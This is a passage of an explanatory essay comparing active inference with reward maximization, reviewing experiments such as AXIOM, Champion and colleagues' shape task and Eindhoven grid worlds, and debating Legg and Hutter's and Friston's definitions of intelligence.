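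Sajid and colleagues also removed the reward, which they regard as the more fundamental test. An active inference agent without preferences ended half its episodes at the frisbee and half in the hole. This makes sense for an agent that acts only to learn the layout, but once it has learned a fixed layout, its behavior no longer has a purpose. The Q-learning agent settled into walking in a circle and explored little, while the Bayesian reward learner sought information much as the active inference agent did. Again, the agents that represent their uncertainty behaved differently from those that don't.

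### Learning where reward is rare

In *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues tested agents that had to learn how their world worked, whereas the frozen-lake agent knew almost everything from the start. Their agent minimizes the free energy of the expected future, the proposed replacement for G. It observes the state directly, so it can gain information only about the parameters of its own model. It trains several neural networks to predict what will happen next. The networks' predictions tend to differ more where the agent has less data, so the size of the difference indicates how much it could learn.

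One of the tasks was the mountain car, which Friston's agent had learned to solve from a demonstration. This agent had to discover the detour without one, and it received no reward until the car reached the goal. Averaged over five runs, it reached the best possible performance after one episode of at most 200 steps.

The researchers compared the active inference agent with two variants. One ignored information gain and chose plans only for their reward. It stayed in the part of the valley that random actions could reach, and on average it failed to learn the task. The other got a bonus for actions whose results its model predicted with high variance, and also did poorly.

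This comparison is much fairer than the one on the lake, because the agents learned from the same kind of experience and had similar models. It shows that directed exploration helps when reward is rare. But the reward-only variant explored only by chance. High variance is also an imperfect guide to what an agent can learn, since variance is high wherever outcomes are noisy. A more demanding test would use a reward learner with a bonus for information gain about its model, though that learner would be almost the same as the active inference agent.

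The other tasks provide weaker evidence about the objective. In Cup Catch, all three agents learned to catch a ball in a cup in about 20 episodes. The researchers suggest that random actions were enough to find the reward. On Half Cheetah, a simulated runner that learned both to run and to flip over, their agent did substantially better after 100 episodes than soft actor-critic, a strong reinforcement learning method. Soft actor-critic doesn't learn a model of the world, and agents that do often need less data. The researchers note that these tasks don't require directed exploration, so their agent's model is a likelier cause of the advantage than the information term.

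The last task, Ant Maze, had no reward. Averaged over four runs, the agent had covered more of the maze after 35 episodes than an agent that acted at random, which is a weak baseline for any exploration method.

Cullen and colleagues tested active inference in the video game Doom in 2018. According to Sajid and colleagues, the active inference agents outperformed reward maximizers, but those reward maximizers were active inference agents with the information term removed. Like the mountain car experiment, this tests whether curiosity helps, not how active inference compares with a reward learner that has its own way of exploring.

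### When the information term backfired

Giving an agent credit for gaining information does not always help. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues found a case in which adding this credit to a working reward maximizer made the agent fail.

In their task, an image shows a square, an ellipse or a heart. The agent has to move squares to the bottom-left corner and the other shapes to the bottom-right. When the shape crosses the bottom edge, the agent gets a reward that is positive near the correct corner, zero in the middle and negative toward the wrong corner. If the shape hasn't crossed after 50 actions, the agent receives −1.

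Champion and colleagues assembled the agent in stages to trace any failure to its source. They began with a network that compresses each image into a few hidden variables and reconstructs the image from them. Next they added a network that predicts how an action will change those variables. Both partial agents acted at random and reconstructed their images properly. Finally, they added a critic, a network that estimates the long-run score of each action. They trained two versions of the complete agent for 500,000 iterations each, one to minimize G and the other to maximize reward. The two versions differed only in the information term.

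The version that maximized reward solved the task except when it sampled its actions from a softmax function, possibly because the critic's scores were too close together. When it mostly took the action it rated best but sometimes acted at random, it outperformed PPO, A2C and DQN, three established deep reinforcement learning methods that the researchers ran with default settings. When it always took the action it rated best, it did about as well as PPO.

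The version that minimized G failed with all three ways of choosing actions. It learned to press "down" almost every time, which earns zero on average because as many shapes start on the left as on the right. Zero is better than the −1 for never reaching the bottom edge. In another test, the researchers trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 iterations and then added just 1% of the information term, which sharply reduced the reward the agents collected.

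The cause seems to be the way the program approximates information gain. In G, information gain counts in an action's favor. The program instead measures how far the state it predicted is from the state it infers after seeing the next image, and it treats that distance as a cost. Take the two-door agent and a sign that is right 80% of the time. Reading the sign moves the agent's belief from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2. The information gain is 0.193 nats, which lowers G. The program's formula would give

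0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.223

and would add this to the score. So the agent avoids any action whose result might change its mind, much like an agent that minimizes F_future. By pressing "down" every time, it becomes an expert at predicting what "down" will do.

In separate calculations with small probability tables, Champion and colleagues found that the standard formula can also fail. If the prior over states in the target distribution differs from the agent's forecast, the formula can assign information a higher value when beliefs change less. They report that deep active inference typically uses this formulation, so the problem extends beyond their own program. Their result is better evidence about these approximations than about G itself, but using active inference on images requires some approximation.

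They also made the reward count for more relative to the information term. At high weights the original critic had trouble predicting such large numbers, so they added layers to it:

| Weight on reward | Original critic, reward only | Original critic, G | Deeper critic, reward only | Deeper critic, G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
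| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

With the deeper critic, the two versions end up almost equal, as the theorems about strong preferences predict. Here, this also means that the agent succeeds to the extent that its information term stops mattering.

Champion and colleagues also tried to reproduce earlier work. An agent that Fountas and colleagues published in 2020 does solve the shape-moving task, but Champion and colleagues struggled to train it in the Animal-AI environment, where the original paper had also reported success. They could not get the code for some other agents, and they found that the definition of G varied from paper to paper. Published scores for deep active inference therefore warrant some caution until other groups have reproduced them.

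### Ten games in ten thousand steps

A more recent system, AXIOM, does much better against deep reinforcement learning. Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues at the company VERSES present it in *AXIOM* (2025) and designed ten simple video games to test it. In each game, colored shapes move around the screen, and the agent controls one of them to score points. The agent sees only pixels and has 10,000 steps to learn.

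AXIOM's world model has four parts. The first groups pixels into objects, each with a position, color and shape. The second assigns each object a type, so that what the agent learns about one ball applies to all similar balls. The third is a library of simple motions, such as falling, sliding and bouncing, which all objects share. The fourth uses the agent's action, the object's state and the nearest other object to predict which motion an object will switch to and what reward will follow. For instance, it can learn that a falling ball starts to bounce when it gets close to a paddle.

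As the model plays, it adds a component when the existing ones can't explain an observation, and it periodically merges redundant components. It updates its beliefs one frame at a time, without the gradient-based training that neural networks need and without storing old frames to learn from again.

The researchers compared AXIOM with two deep reinforcement learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3. BBF learns the value of each action directly with a large neural network. DreamerV3 learns a neural world model and trains its policy on imagined experience. AXIOM's average reward was similar to or higher than theirs in every game.

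The two baselines are strong reward learners, but they started with less knowledge than AXIOM. AXIOM assumes from the start that the world consists of objects that move in simple ways and affect each other when they are close, and the researchers built the games to fit this description. The baselines had to learn everything from pixels. The researchers acknowledge this difference. They aimed to show that a few general assumptions, like those people seem to bring to a new game, let an agent learn quickly.

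AXIOM's win over DreamerV3 is good evidence for that claim, but it doesn't separate the effect of the world model from that of the objective, because the two agents differ in both. AXIOM predicts reward along with everything else, so a planner that maximized reward could use the same model. Measuring what the objective contributes requires switching the information term on and off while leaving the rest of the agent unchanged.

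AXIOM's scores are sensitive to built-in knowledge about the world. The system normally learns how close two objects have to be before they interact. When the researchers instead set this distance by hand for each game, it collected more reward in most of them. They prefer the version that learns the distance because it needs no tuning for individual games. They also say that they have not yet applied AXIOM to the complicated control tasks typical of reinforcement learning.

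### Removing one term at a time

Researchers at Eindhoven have tested the terms of expected free energy (G) separately in small grid worlds. Their agents share a world model but differ in the corrections that distinguish planning with G from expected-reward planning and from KL control. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* reports three of these tests, two with 200 episodes and one with 100.

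One environment is a T-maze. Another, the Reactivity Maze, resembles the problem of the animal crossing the river. One of two places is the goal, worth 1, and a wrong choice is worth −1. A cue shows which place is right, but after visiting the cue the agent lands somewhere at random and has to choose its next move based on where it landed. It can also settle for a safe outcome worth 0.33. In the last environment, DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room, and it sees only the nine squares around it. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent succeeded.

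| Method | T-maze | Reactivity Maze | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational planning with G | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Sophisticated inference | 100 | 94 | Too large to run |
| Standard scheme with fixed plans | 100 | 61 | Too large to run |
| Expected-reward planning | 52 | 17 | 89 |
| KL control | 48 | 0 | 4 |

The T-maze scores of 48% and 52% are no better than guessing, and neither agent ever visited the cue. In the Reactivity Maze, three of the methods use G, but they score 100%, 94% and 61%. The standard scheme visited the cue in only 66% of episodes because it doesn't anticipate that it can react to what it learns. How an agent plans can therefore matter a great deal even when the objective stays the same.

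The expected-reward planner in these tests can't plan to act on what it will learn from the cue, as a reward maximizer that plans over its beliefs can. In the Reactivity Maze, the agent with G earned the maximum reward of 1 in every episode, so some policy always earns it, and an exact reward maximizer with the same model would find one.

The result still has some practical value. Exact planning over beliefs soon takes too much computation, and here a planner that needs less did just as well when it got credit for gaining information. This supports the suggestion that such credit can make up for a planner's failure to anticipate what it will learn.

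In DoorKey the information terms brought no benefit. The agent comes across the key and the door as it moves around, so it doesn't need to seek out information. Both of the better methods succeeded in 89% of episodes, but the one with the information terms took slightly longer, averaging 30.7 steps against 27.3.

Nuijten and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes in each of three more environments. In their version of Frozen Lake, the agent has noisy sensors for holes and can switch them permanently to a more accurate mode. RockSample has three rocks of unknown quality. The agent can check a rock from a distance, collect it for a reward or a penalty, or leave for a fixed reward of 1. In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold among hidden dangers. It relies on faint signals from neighboring squares, which it can sharpen for one step at a time.

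| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL control | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Expected-reward planning | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimizing planning | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier scheme without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full planning with G | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The earlier scheme penalizes ambiguity but has no novelty term. Penalizing ambiguity was enough in Frozen Lake, where switching the sensors makes all later observations less ambiguous, but not in RockSample, because checking a rock yields a single reading and changes nothing else. Only the agent with the novelty term checked any rocks, and it collected 98.7% of the good ones. The others all walked straight to the exit. Even the agent with the novelty term failed in most episodes of Wumpus World, where one reading seldom shows which neighboring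 square is dangerous.

These experiments are careful tests of the information terms. All five methods used the same model of each environment and did not need to approximate its probabilities. However, the researchers tuned the update speed separately for each method and environment.

But the row for expected-reward planning does not show what reward maximization can do in RockSample. Collecting an unchecked rock loses reward on average, so only a planner that takes its future beliefs into account has a reason to check. Smith and Simmons introduced RockSample in 2004 in a paper on this type of planner, which maximizes reward over beliefs. The results still lack a comparison between such a planner and the full agent that measures both reward and computing time.

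### Staying alive without a reward

Scoring agents by reward favors the reward maximizer by definition. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compared agents by how long they survived and how widely they roamed.

The agents live on a 5-by-5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each step uses one unit of energy, a meal provides 15, and an agent can store at most 30. An agent that runs out dies. Each source fills and empties at random, and an agent must stand on a source to tell whether it contains food.

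One agent follows the maximum occupancy principle and tries only to keep its future actions varied. Death leaves no actions to choose from, so this agent avoids it even though it has no preference for survival. The active inference agent prefers all states equally except running out of energy, to which it gives a low probability. A third agent looks five steps ahead and maximizes empowerment, the influence of its actions on what it will observe.

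The comparison between the first two is well controlled because both update their beliefs in the same way and use the same planning method, which finds the best action for every combination of position, energy and belief. To use this method for active inference, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote rewrote sophisticated inference as a Bellman equation with a discount factor. The computation needed for planning then grows in proportion to the number of steps ahead instead of exponentially. They stored values only for beliefs in steps of a tenth, which gives about 94,000 combinations, and interpolated between them.

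Over 100 episodes, the maximum occupancy agent regularly traveled between the two food sources, while the active inference agent stayed near one and survived a long time. The empowerment agent also stayed near one source, but its five-step horizon didn't extend to the other source.

The active inference agent's behavior depended heavily on its precision, the parameter γ in the softmax function. When Mylonas and Moreno-Bote raised it from 0.5 to 10, the agent survived longer, but the entropy of its position fell from 2.7 nats to 0.7, equivalent to going from spreading its time evenly over about 15 squares to spreading it over two. At a precision of 0.8, it survived about as long as the maximum occupancy agent but made only 3.8 trips between the food sources per thousand steps, compared with the other agent's 13.3.

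Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that their agent both explores and survives, while active inference trades one for the other. Their results on the grid support this. But the maximum occupancy agent is built to do something close to roaming, while an agent whose only strong preference is to stay alive has little reason to roam. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote describe their agent as having no parameter to tune, although the general theory includes a weight on the variety of future states, which they set to zero for simplicity.

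Part of the active inference agent's tendency to stay at its food source also comes from the way its observations are modeled. Away from food, the agent receives two meaningless readings, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, which contribute 1.39 nats of ambiguity to G. On a food source, one of the readings becomes reliable and the ambiguity drops to 0.69 nats. Each step away from food therefore adds an extra 0.69 nats of ambiguity, whether or not the agent is hungry. If the agent received no reading about a source unless it was standing there, it would know just as much, but this difference would disappear.

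The study does not include an agent that maximizes an ordinary reward. A natural choice would be an agent that receives one point for every step it survives, since avoiding starvation is also the active inference agent's only explicit goal. If both agents had the same beliefs and planning method, any difference in their behavior would have to come from their objectives.

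## Which account better defines goal-directed intelligence?

Judging whether the agent that roamed the 5-by-5 grid was more intelligent than the one that stayed near its food requires a standard that doesn't already favor roaming, survival or reward. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as success at many tasks, measured in reward. Friston and colleagues define it as gathering evidence for a model of one's own world. The reward definition is more useful for distinguishing intelligent systems from others and comparing them, but the goals used to measure success may not be the agent's own. The free-energy definition treats goals as part of the agent, but it covers almost everything that exists unless conditions about planning are added.

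### Success in many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) began with psychologists' definitions of intelligence. Most described an individual who interacts with an environment, can succeed or fail at something, and doesn't fully know the environment beforehand. From these they drew an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

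To make this precise, they needed a way to give the agent a goal. Building one in would limit each agent to a single goal, and explaining it in words would exclude dogs and cats. They chose reward, which works like the treats an animal trainer uses. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ)

Here π is the agent, which is any rule that picks an action based on everything that has happened so far. μ is an environment, which determines how likely each observation and reward is after each history. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π,μ) is the expected total reward for π in μ. Because this total is at most 1, the formula needs no discount factor.

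K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test.

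Suppose there were only three environments. In the first, one of two buttons always pays. In the second, pressing a button pays only if the agent pressed the other one last time. The third is chess. The lengths and scores here are invented:

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Chess computer | Simple learner | Learner that remembers its last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 2 bits | 0.250 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
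| Switching pays | 4 bits | 0.063 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.001 | 0.256 | 0.281 |

Legg and Hutter rank real and imaginary agents on a single scale. They place the chess computer Deep Blue below a program that only records which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess. The top-ranked agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with past experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter don't know where a human would rank, but suggest that some learning algorithms might compare better with humans than expected, since much of the human brain is specialized for human senses.

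Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter regard this as a problem for tests of intelligence rather than for the definition. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) proposes a way to estimate Υ.

### Evidence for one's own existence

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the company VERSES, defines intelligence as "the capacity to accumulate evidence for a generative model of one's sensed world". Evidence is the probability of the system's observations under the model, so a system accumulates evidence by keeping its surprise low. The paper calls this "self-evidencing".

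Under active inference, a system separate from its surroundings has a boundary, and it persists only if it can predict and control what happens there. Friston and colleagues take this to involve an implicit model of the outside world. The system's continued existence in its characteristic way is then evidence for that model. Perception, learning and action all add to this evidence, and the system's preferences, which are part of the model, define "the kind of thing I am". A system that plans ahead will minimize expected free energy, G, so Friston and colleagues conclude that being intelligent partly means being curious.

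They also reverse the usual relation between intelligence and optimization. In their view, current AI systems are general-purpose optimizers, and optimization becomes intelligent only when it improves a system's beliefs about what causes its data. A Bayesian reward learner is a special case, with a very precise preference for one outcome, called reward, and very vague preferences about everything else.

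This definition doesn't distinguish a reflex from a plan. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, do so with three grades of behavior:

| Grade | How the system acts | Suggested examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | It brings about the sensations it predicts, without anticipating later consequences | Thermostats, reflexes, Q-learning |
| Sentient | It compares plans by the observations it expects from them | Perhaps insects and neurons grown in a dish |
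| Intentional | It also aims for a particular future state and works back from it | Perhaps mammals |

"Sentient" is a technical term here, and the paper leaves open whether its mathematics could explain feelings.

An agent at the intentional grade uses *inductive planning*. It works backward from the goal, finding the states that could lead there, then the states that could lead to those, until it reaches its current state. It then penalizes any move that makes no progress. If the goal is twelve moves away and each step offers four possible moves, an exhaustive search would consider about 17 million sequences. An agent that already knows which neighboring states are closer to the goal can look just a few moves ahead.

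The neurons listed in the table come from a 2022 experiment in which a cell culture learned to move a paddle in the video game Pong. When the culture missed the ball, the experimenters stimulated it with unpredictable noise. Friston and colleagues simulated the culture with an agent that minimized free energy and had no intended goal. The agent learned the game but failed at a harder version, and adding inductive planning restored its performance.

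They claim that reinforcement learning can't explain either of the two higher grades. Part of their argument is that nobody knows what a cell culture finds rewarding, whereas the free energy principle implies that it will avoid surprise. But if the culture avoids noise, a reward theorist can treat noise as a punishment. Their claim about reinforcement learning is more plausible for Q-learning and similar methods, which don't model the consequences of actions. A reward maximizer that plans over its beliefs does model them, and backward induction, from which inductive planning takes its name, is a standard way to maximize reward. The grades therefore distinguish agents by how they plan, and an agent at any grade can have either objective.

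### Stones, thermostats and bacteria

A good definition of intelligence should attribute little or none to a rock. Friston and colleagues say that their approach applies "from rocks to rockstars". They add that rocks are not agents as such, but that the inside of a rock in some sense "knows" its surroundings are below the melting point of rock. If intelligence is the capacity for self-evidencing, a rock seems to have a little, and the definition sets no threshold for how much more a system needs to be an agent.

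A stone doesn't score zero on universal intelligence either. We can treat it as an agent that always takes the same action, and some environments reward that action. Its score is low because it doesn't switch when an environment rewards a different action.

The same test works for a thermostat. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat switches it on when the room gets cold, making the room colder, and never corrects the mistake. A learner would soon reverse its behavior. On the free-energy account, the thermostat is graded as reactive, which is reasonable, but that result comes from the added condition about planning.

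Systems are harder to compare under self-evidencing. A system that senses only darkness and gives darkness a probability of 0.99 has an average surprise of 0.01 nats. An animal that sees sixteen equally likely scenes, and has a perfect model of how often each occurs, has an average surprise of 2.77 nats. Measured by evidence per observation, the system in the dark would score higher than the animal. Friston and colleagues could reply that more elaborate systems represent more about their surroundings, and that we should compare models of the same data. That seems right, but it requires a measure of how much a system represents, which their definition doesn't supply.

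Persistence can't be the measure of intelligence, since a stone lasts longer than a mouse. Legg and Hutter also point out that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

Legg and Hutter's own scale has a weakness, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with a one-bit command for chess, chess would have a weight of 0.5 and the chess computer would score higher than both learners in the table. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple languages to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they acknowledge that nobody has found an elegant way to remove the dependence.

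### Whose goal is it?

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent's goal is to collect whatever reward the environment provides. This lets a tester set any task by choosing what to reward, but it is less satisfactory as an account of the agent's own goals. For example, a cat tested with treats it doesn't want will do badly, even if it is planning skillfully to get out of the room.

Legg and Hutter argue that intelligence without an objective would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. But the cat has an objective, which anyone watching the door can observe. One of the definitions they started from, by the psychologist Robert Sternberg, avoids this problem by defining intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want in life. Legg and Hutter's best answer is probably that they are measuring how well an agent would do at each goal if it had that goal. In that case, their test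 measures intelligence only in agents that want the reward.

Active inference fits the cat better, because the cat's preferences are part of its model and stay with it when it moves from one room to another. This difference is smaller for a simulated agent, since its preferences are usually a list of numbers that a researcher wrote. Self-evidencing also makes it too easy to have a goal. A stone is characteristically solid, but it would be strange to say that it is trying to stay solid. The intentional grade sets a better condition by requiring the agent to represent an end state and choose its actions because they lead there.

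### Curiosity and staying alive

Legg and Hutter give curiosity credit only when it leads to reward. In one of their examples, an agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 per cycle. Another agent explores for 80 cycles, earning an average of 0.2 per cycle, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles, the first has 90 points and the second has 36. The explorer takes the lead after 640 cycles, so whether its curiosity counts as intelligent depends on how long the rewards continue.

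They treat survival the same way. The formula assumes that the agent can always take another action, so an environment can stop rewarding the agent but can't destroy it. Valuing survival helps an agent only in environments where death would end its rewards.

Friston and colleagues make self-maintenance and exploration part of intelligence itself. This helps in describing organisms, which have to maintain themselves and often explore without an obvious benefit, but it is more debatable for machines. Friston and colleagues say that an AI system will be closer to genuine intelligence when it takes the initiative to ask us questions. A system that answered every question correctly but never asked one would fall short of that standard, whereas it would score lower on Legg and Hutter's measure only if asking would have brought it more reward.

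### Success or process?

Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligent actions are the ones most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, even if they fail. In their example, someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one, and the player wins the note by answering "yes". By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "yes", but the questioner secretly plans to shoot the player for saying it then. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Averaging over many environments gives such lucky mistakes little effect on measured intelligence.

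They still judge an agent only by its behavior, and say it doesn't matter whether the agent "looks intelligent on the inside". The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle objected to such behavioral tests, arguing that a machine could pass by looking up its answers in an enormous table. Under Friston and colleagues' grades, such a machine would count as reactive however well it performed, which matches the intuition that looking up an answer is different from working it out.

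In practice the two standards are closer than this example suggests. With ten possible observations at each step, a table that covers every history of twenty steps needs 10²⁰ entries. A smaller table has gaps, and the machine does badly when it reaches one. In a maze with a fixed goal, a trained Q-learning agent can do as well as an inductive planner. If the goal moves and both agents learn its new position, the planner can work out a new route, while the Q-learner has to retrain. Success in a wide enough range of environments is therefore good evidence of planning or learning, though not proof.

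### Does the free energy principle fit everything?

Many critics object that the free energy principle fits anything that persists, so it can't explain what is special about intelligence. Steven Byrnes, in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), calls it an "unfalsifiable tautology" but doesn't think this alone makes it useless. Noether's theorem, which derives a conservation law from each symmetry in physics, also follows from its premises, but physicists who tried to avoid it would end up proving it again. But Byrnes says he has yet to find a claim about how the brain works that is easier to understand with the free energy principle than without it.

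Byrnes uses a thermostat to show what the free energy principle leaves out. In active inference terms, the thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and makes the prediction come true. If its spring sticks, or if two thermostats have to agree before the heater comes on, an engineer who thinks in terms of feedback can easily work out what will happen, but Byrnes expects someone who thinks in terms of predictions to struggle. He adds that a weather-forecasting computer makes predictions in the ordinary sense, so using the same word for the thermostat obscures the ability to forecast, which matters most for planning.

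Byrnes also argues that perception and action need different algorithms, because the observation that follows a failed prediction shows what the right prediction would have been, while the result of a failed action doesn't show which action would have worked. He also objects that people can want something without expecting it, or the reverse. Active inference can represent this difference, but only by keeping preferences separate from forecasts.

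The principle's breadth also makes evidence for it hard to interpret. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (Gershman, 2019) separates the principle's distinctive predictions from those it shares with older theories, such as the view that the brain performs Bayesian inference. An experiment that confirms a shared prediction supports the older theory just as much.

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, find a similar problem with the boundary between an agent and its environment. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are tools for working out which variables in a model are independent, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries. For example, once we know the current through a household's electricity meter, learning about the power station may give us no more information about the appliances. That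 makes the meter a Pearl blanket, but it doesn't make the household an agent. Baltieri, a co-author, explains that conclusions about what exists need further metaphysical premises. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the warning but see a continuum between the two interpretations.

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (Leventov, 2023) defends the principle by separating it from the theories that researchers build with it. Researchers use the principle to derive equations for a class of systems, then match the terms to something measurable, such as neural activity. A test can refute the resulting model but not the principle. *The math is not the territory* (Andrews, 2021) draws on a similar distinction in the philosophy of science, between a model's structure and what scientists take it to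 represent. It argues that both supporters and critics have largely misjudged the principle.

The two-door game shows how such a test could work. Suppose a player's choices with several signs fit an active inference model with β = 0.8. With a sign that is right 60% of the time, the model predicts that the player will open a door, because the threshold for waiting is about 1.12. Consistent waiting would be evidence against the model. A researcher could make the model fit by choosing a new β for each sign, but it would then no longer predict the player's choice with the next sign.

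Leventov also argues that feedback diagrams work well for systems that engineers design, but that a more general framework such as active inference may help with brains and neural networks, which grow or learn their structure. He thinks active inference also clarifies what goals are, writing that "Goals are just beliefs about the future." This definition is neat, but it doesn't distinguish goals from other beliefs about the future, such as weather forecasts.

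Leventov's most important concession is that the free energy principle does not seem to be a theory of agency by itself. In the principle's recent form, a system's internal states encode beliefs about what is happening outside it over the same period, but this does not give the system preferences about the future. Leventov therefore treats active inference as inspired by the principle rather than derived from it. This makes active inference easier to defend as a testable theory of agents, but it undermines the claim that a thing is intelligent merely because it persists.

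The charge of tautology is slightly unfair, because the counterexamples in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* show that some of the original mathematics needed extra assumptions. Whether a particular animal satisfies those assumptions is an empirical question. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston notes how often the foundational papers use phrases such as "as if" and "appears to". A ball rolling downhill also moves as if it wanted to reach the bottom, so a definition of intelligence needs more than as-if descriptions.

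### Any behavior maximizes some reward

Reward has the same problem. If we give a stone one point for every second it stays still, it is a perfect reward maximizer. An observer who can choose the reward after seeing the behavior can explain any behavior this way. According to *The utilitarian brain* (Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues, 2023), critics of behaviorism, including Karl Popper, complained that its notion of reward was too flexible to be falsifiable.

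One solution is to fix the reward independently of the behavior it is used to predict. A researcher might measure how many seeds an animal will give up for a nut in one cage, then use that measurement to predict its choices in a maze. The thesis of "Reward is enough" also needs an independently fixed reward. We can test whether the squirrel's abilities increase its reward if that reward is defined as survival time, but not if it is defined as whatever the squirrel turns out to pursue. In active inference, the preference distribution also has to stay fixed from one experiment to the next, so this solution doesn't favor either account.

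Legg and Hutter's solution is to choose the environments in advance and score the agent on its performance in all of them. This works only if the environments are suitably weighted. Suppose an agent presses "left" or "right" ten times, and a hidden sequence determines which press earns a point each time. If all 1,024 sequences are equally likely, past results contain no information about the next one, so every agent averages five points, whether it learns or always presses left.

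If only the two simplest sequences are possible, all left and all right, the stone gets ten points in one case and none in the other, so its average is still five. A learner that starts with "left" and switches after a failure gets ten or nine, for an average of 9.5. The learner scores higher than the stone because the measure gives more weight to simple environments.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance in a wide range of environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to weight them. This disagreement is serious because the measure then needs another weighting. A designer could list the environments that matter for a particular purpose, such as the homes where a care robot will work. The resulting measure would be more useful to the designer but would no longer be a universal measure of intelligence.

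### Keeping reward and information separate

Hemmatian and colleagues think that neither seeking reward nor reducing uncertainty can replace the other. They criticize Friston's claim that the most valuable outcomes are the least surprising ones, using medical testing as one counterexample. Suppose a scan leaves a 1% chance of cancer, and that missing a cancer counts as a loss of 1,000 units and a false alarm as a loss of one. Ordering another test has an expected loss of 0.99, and doing nothing has an expected loss of 10. The doctor should order the test even though the most likely outcome is that the patient is healthy.

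Hemmatian and colleagues also mention people who have died for political ideals they thought had almost no chance of success. A defender of active inference could say that such people "expect" to live up to their ideals in some deeper sense. Hemmatian and colleagues reply that this stretches "expectation" until the theory becomes almost impossible to test.

One proposed model has a factor for information and another for utility, each with its own parameter, so experimenters could estimate how much each factor contributes in a given situation. The proposal leaves the details of the estimation to future work, so there is no evidence yet that the model fits behavior better than its rivals.

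The critics exempt active inference models that include a separate preference distribution. In these models, expected free energy (G) already has one term for preferences and one for information. The remaining difference is whether to fix the relative weight of the two terms in advance or estimate it from behavior.

For example, suppose a volunteer will pay up to 20 cents to learn how a fair coin landed when nothing depends on the answer. The result gives 0.69 nats of information, so the volunteer is paying about 29 cents per nat. If the volunteer values information in proportion to nats, they should pay up to 60 cents for the result of a fair eight-sided die, which gives three times as much information. A pure reward maximizer would pay nothing in either case. If the volunteer would pay at most 20 cents for the coin and 25 for the die, that would be evidence against both models.

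### Variety under constraints

A more abstract compromise treats intelligent behavior as maximizing entropy (roughly, variety) within constraints. In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer argues that active inference, empowerment and the maximum occupancy principle are all versions of this idea, which he calls "the kernel of intelligence and agency".

Empowerment is the clearest case. It is the largest value, over all ways of choosing actions A, of

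I(A;O) = H(O) − H(O|A)

where O is what the agent will observe. The first term is high when many observations are possible, and subtracting the second requires the agent to control which one occurs. An agent facing four doors that lead to four different rooms has an empowerment of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If the doors are locked, or if each leads to a random room, its empowerment is zero.

A stone has no empowerment because it has no actions to choose from. But empowerment measures an agent's opportunities rather than how well the agent uses them, so an unintelligent person in a power station's control room has more empowerment than a brilliant person in a locked cell.

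In active inference, the limits come from the agent's model and preferences. The maximum occupancy agent seems to have no such limits, but Kiefer finds an implicit one in how a modeler divides the world into states and actions. If the modeler had listed several "actions" that a dead agent could take, all without effect, the agent would have less reason to stay alive.

Reward fits the scheme as another constraint, and the theorems about strong preferences cover the case where reward outweighs the entropy. The scheme is useful for comparing objectives but too broad to define intelligence. The molecules of a gas in a sealed box also spread out as much as their total energy allows, and nobody thinks the gas has a goal. An animal differs from the gas in that it can predict the results of different actions and choose between them.
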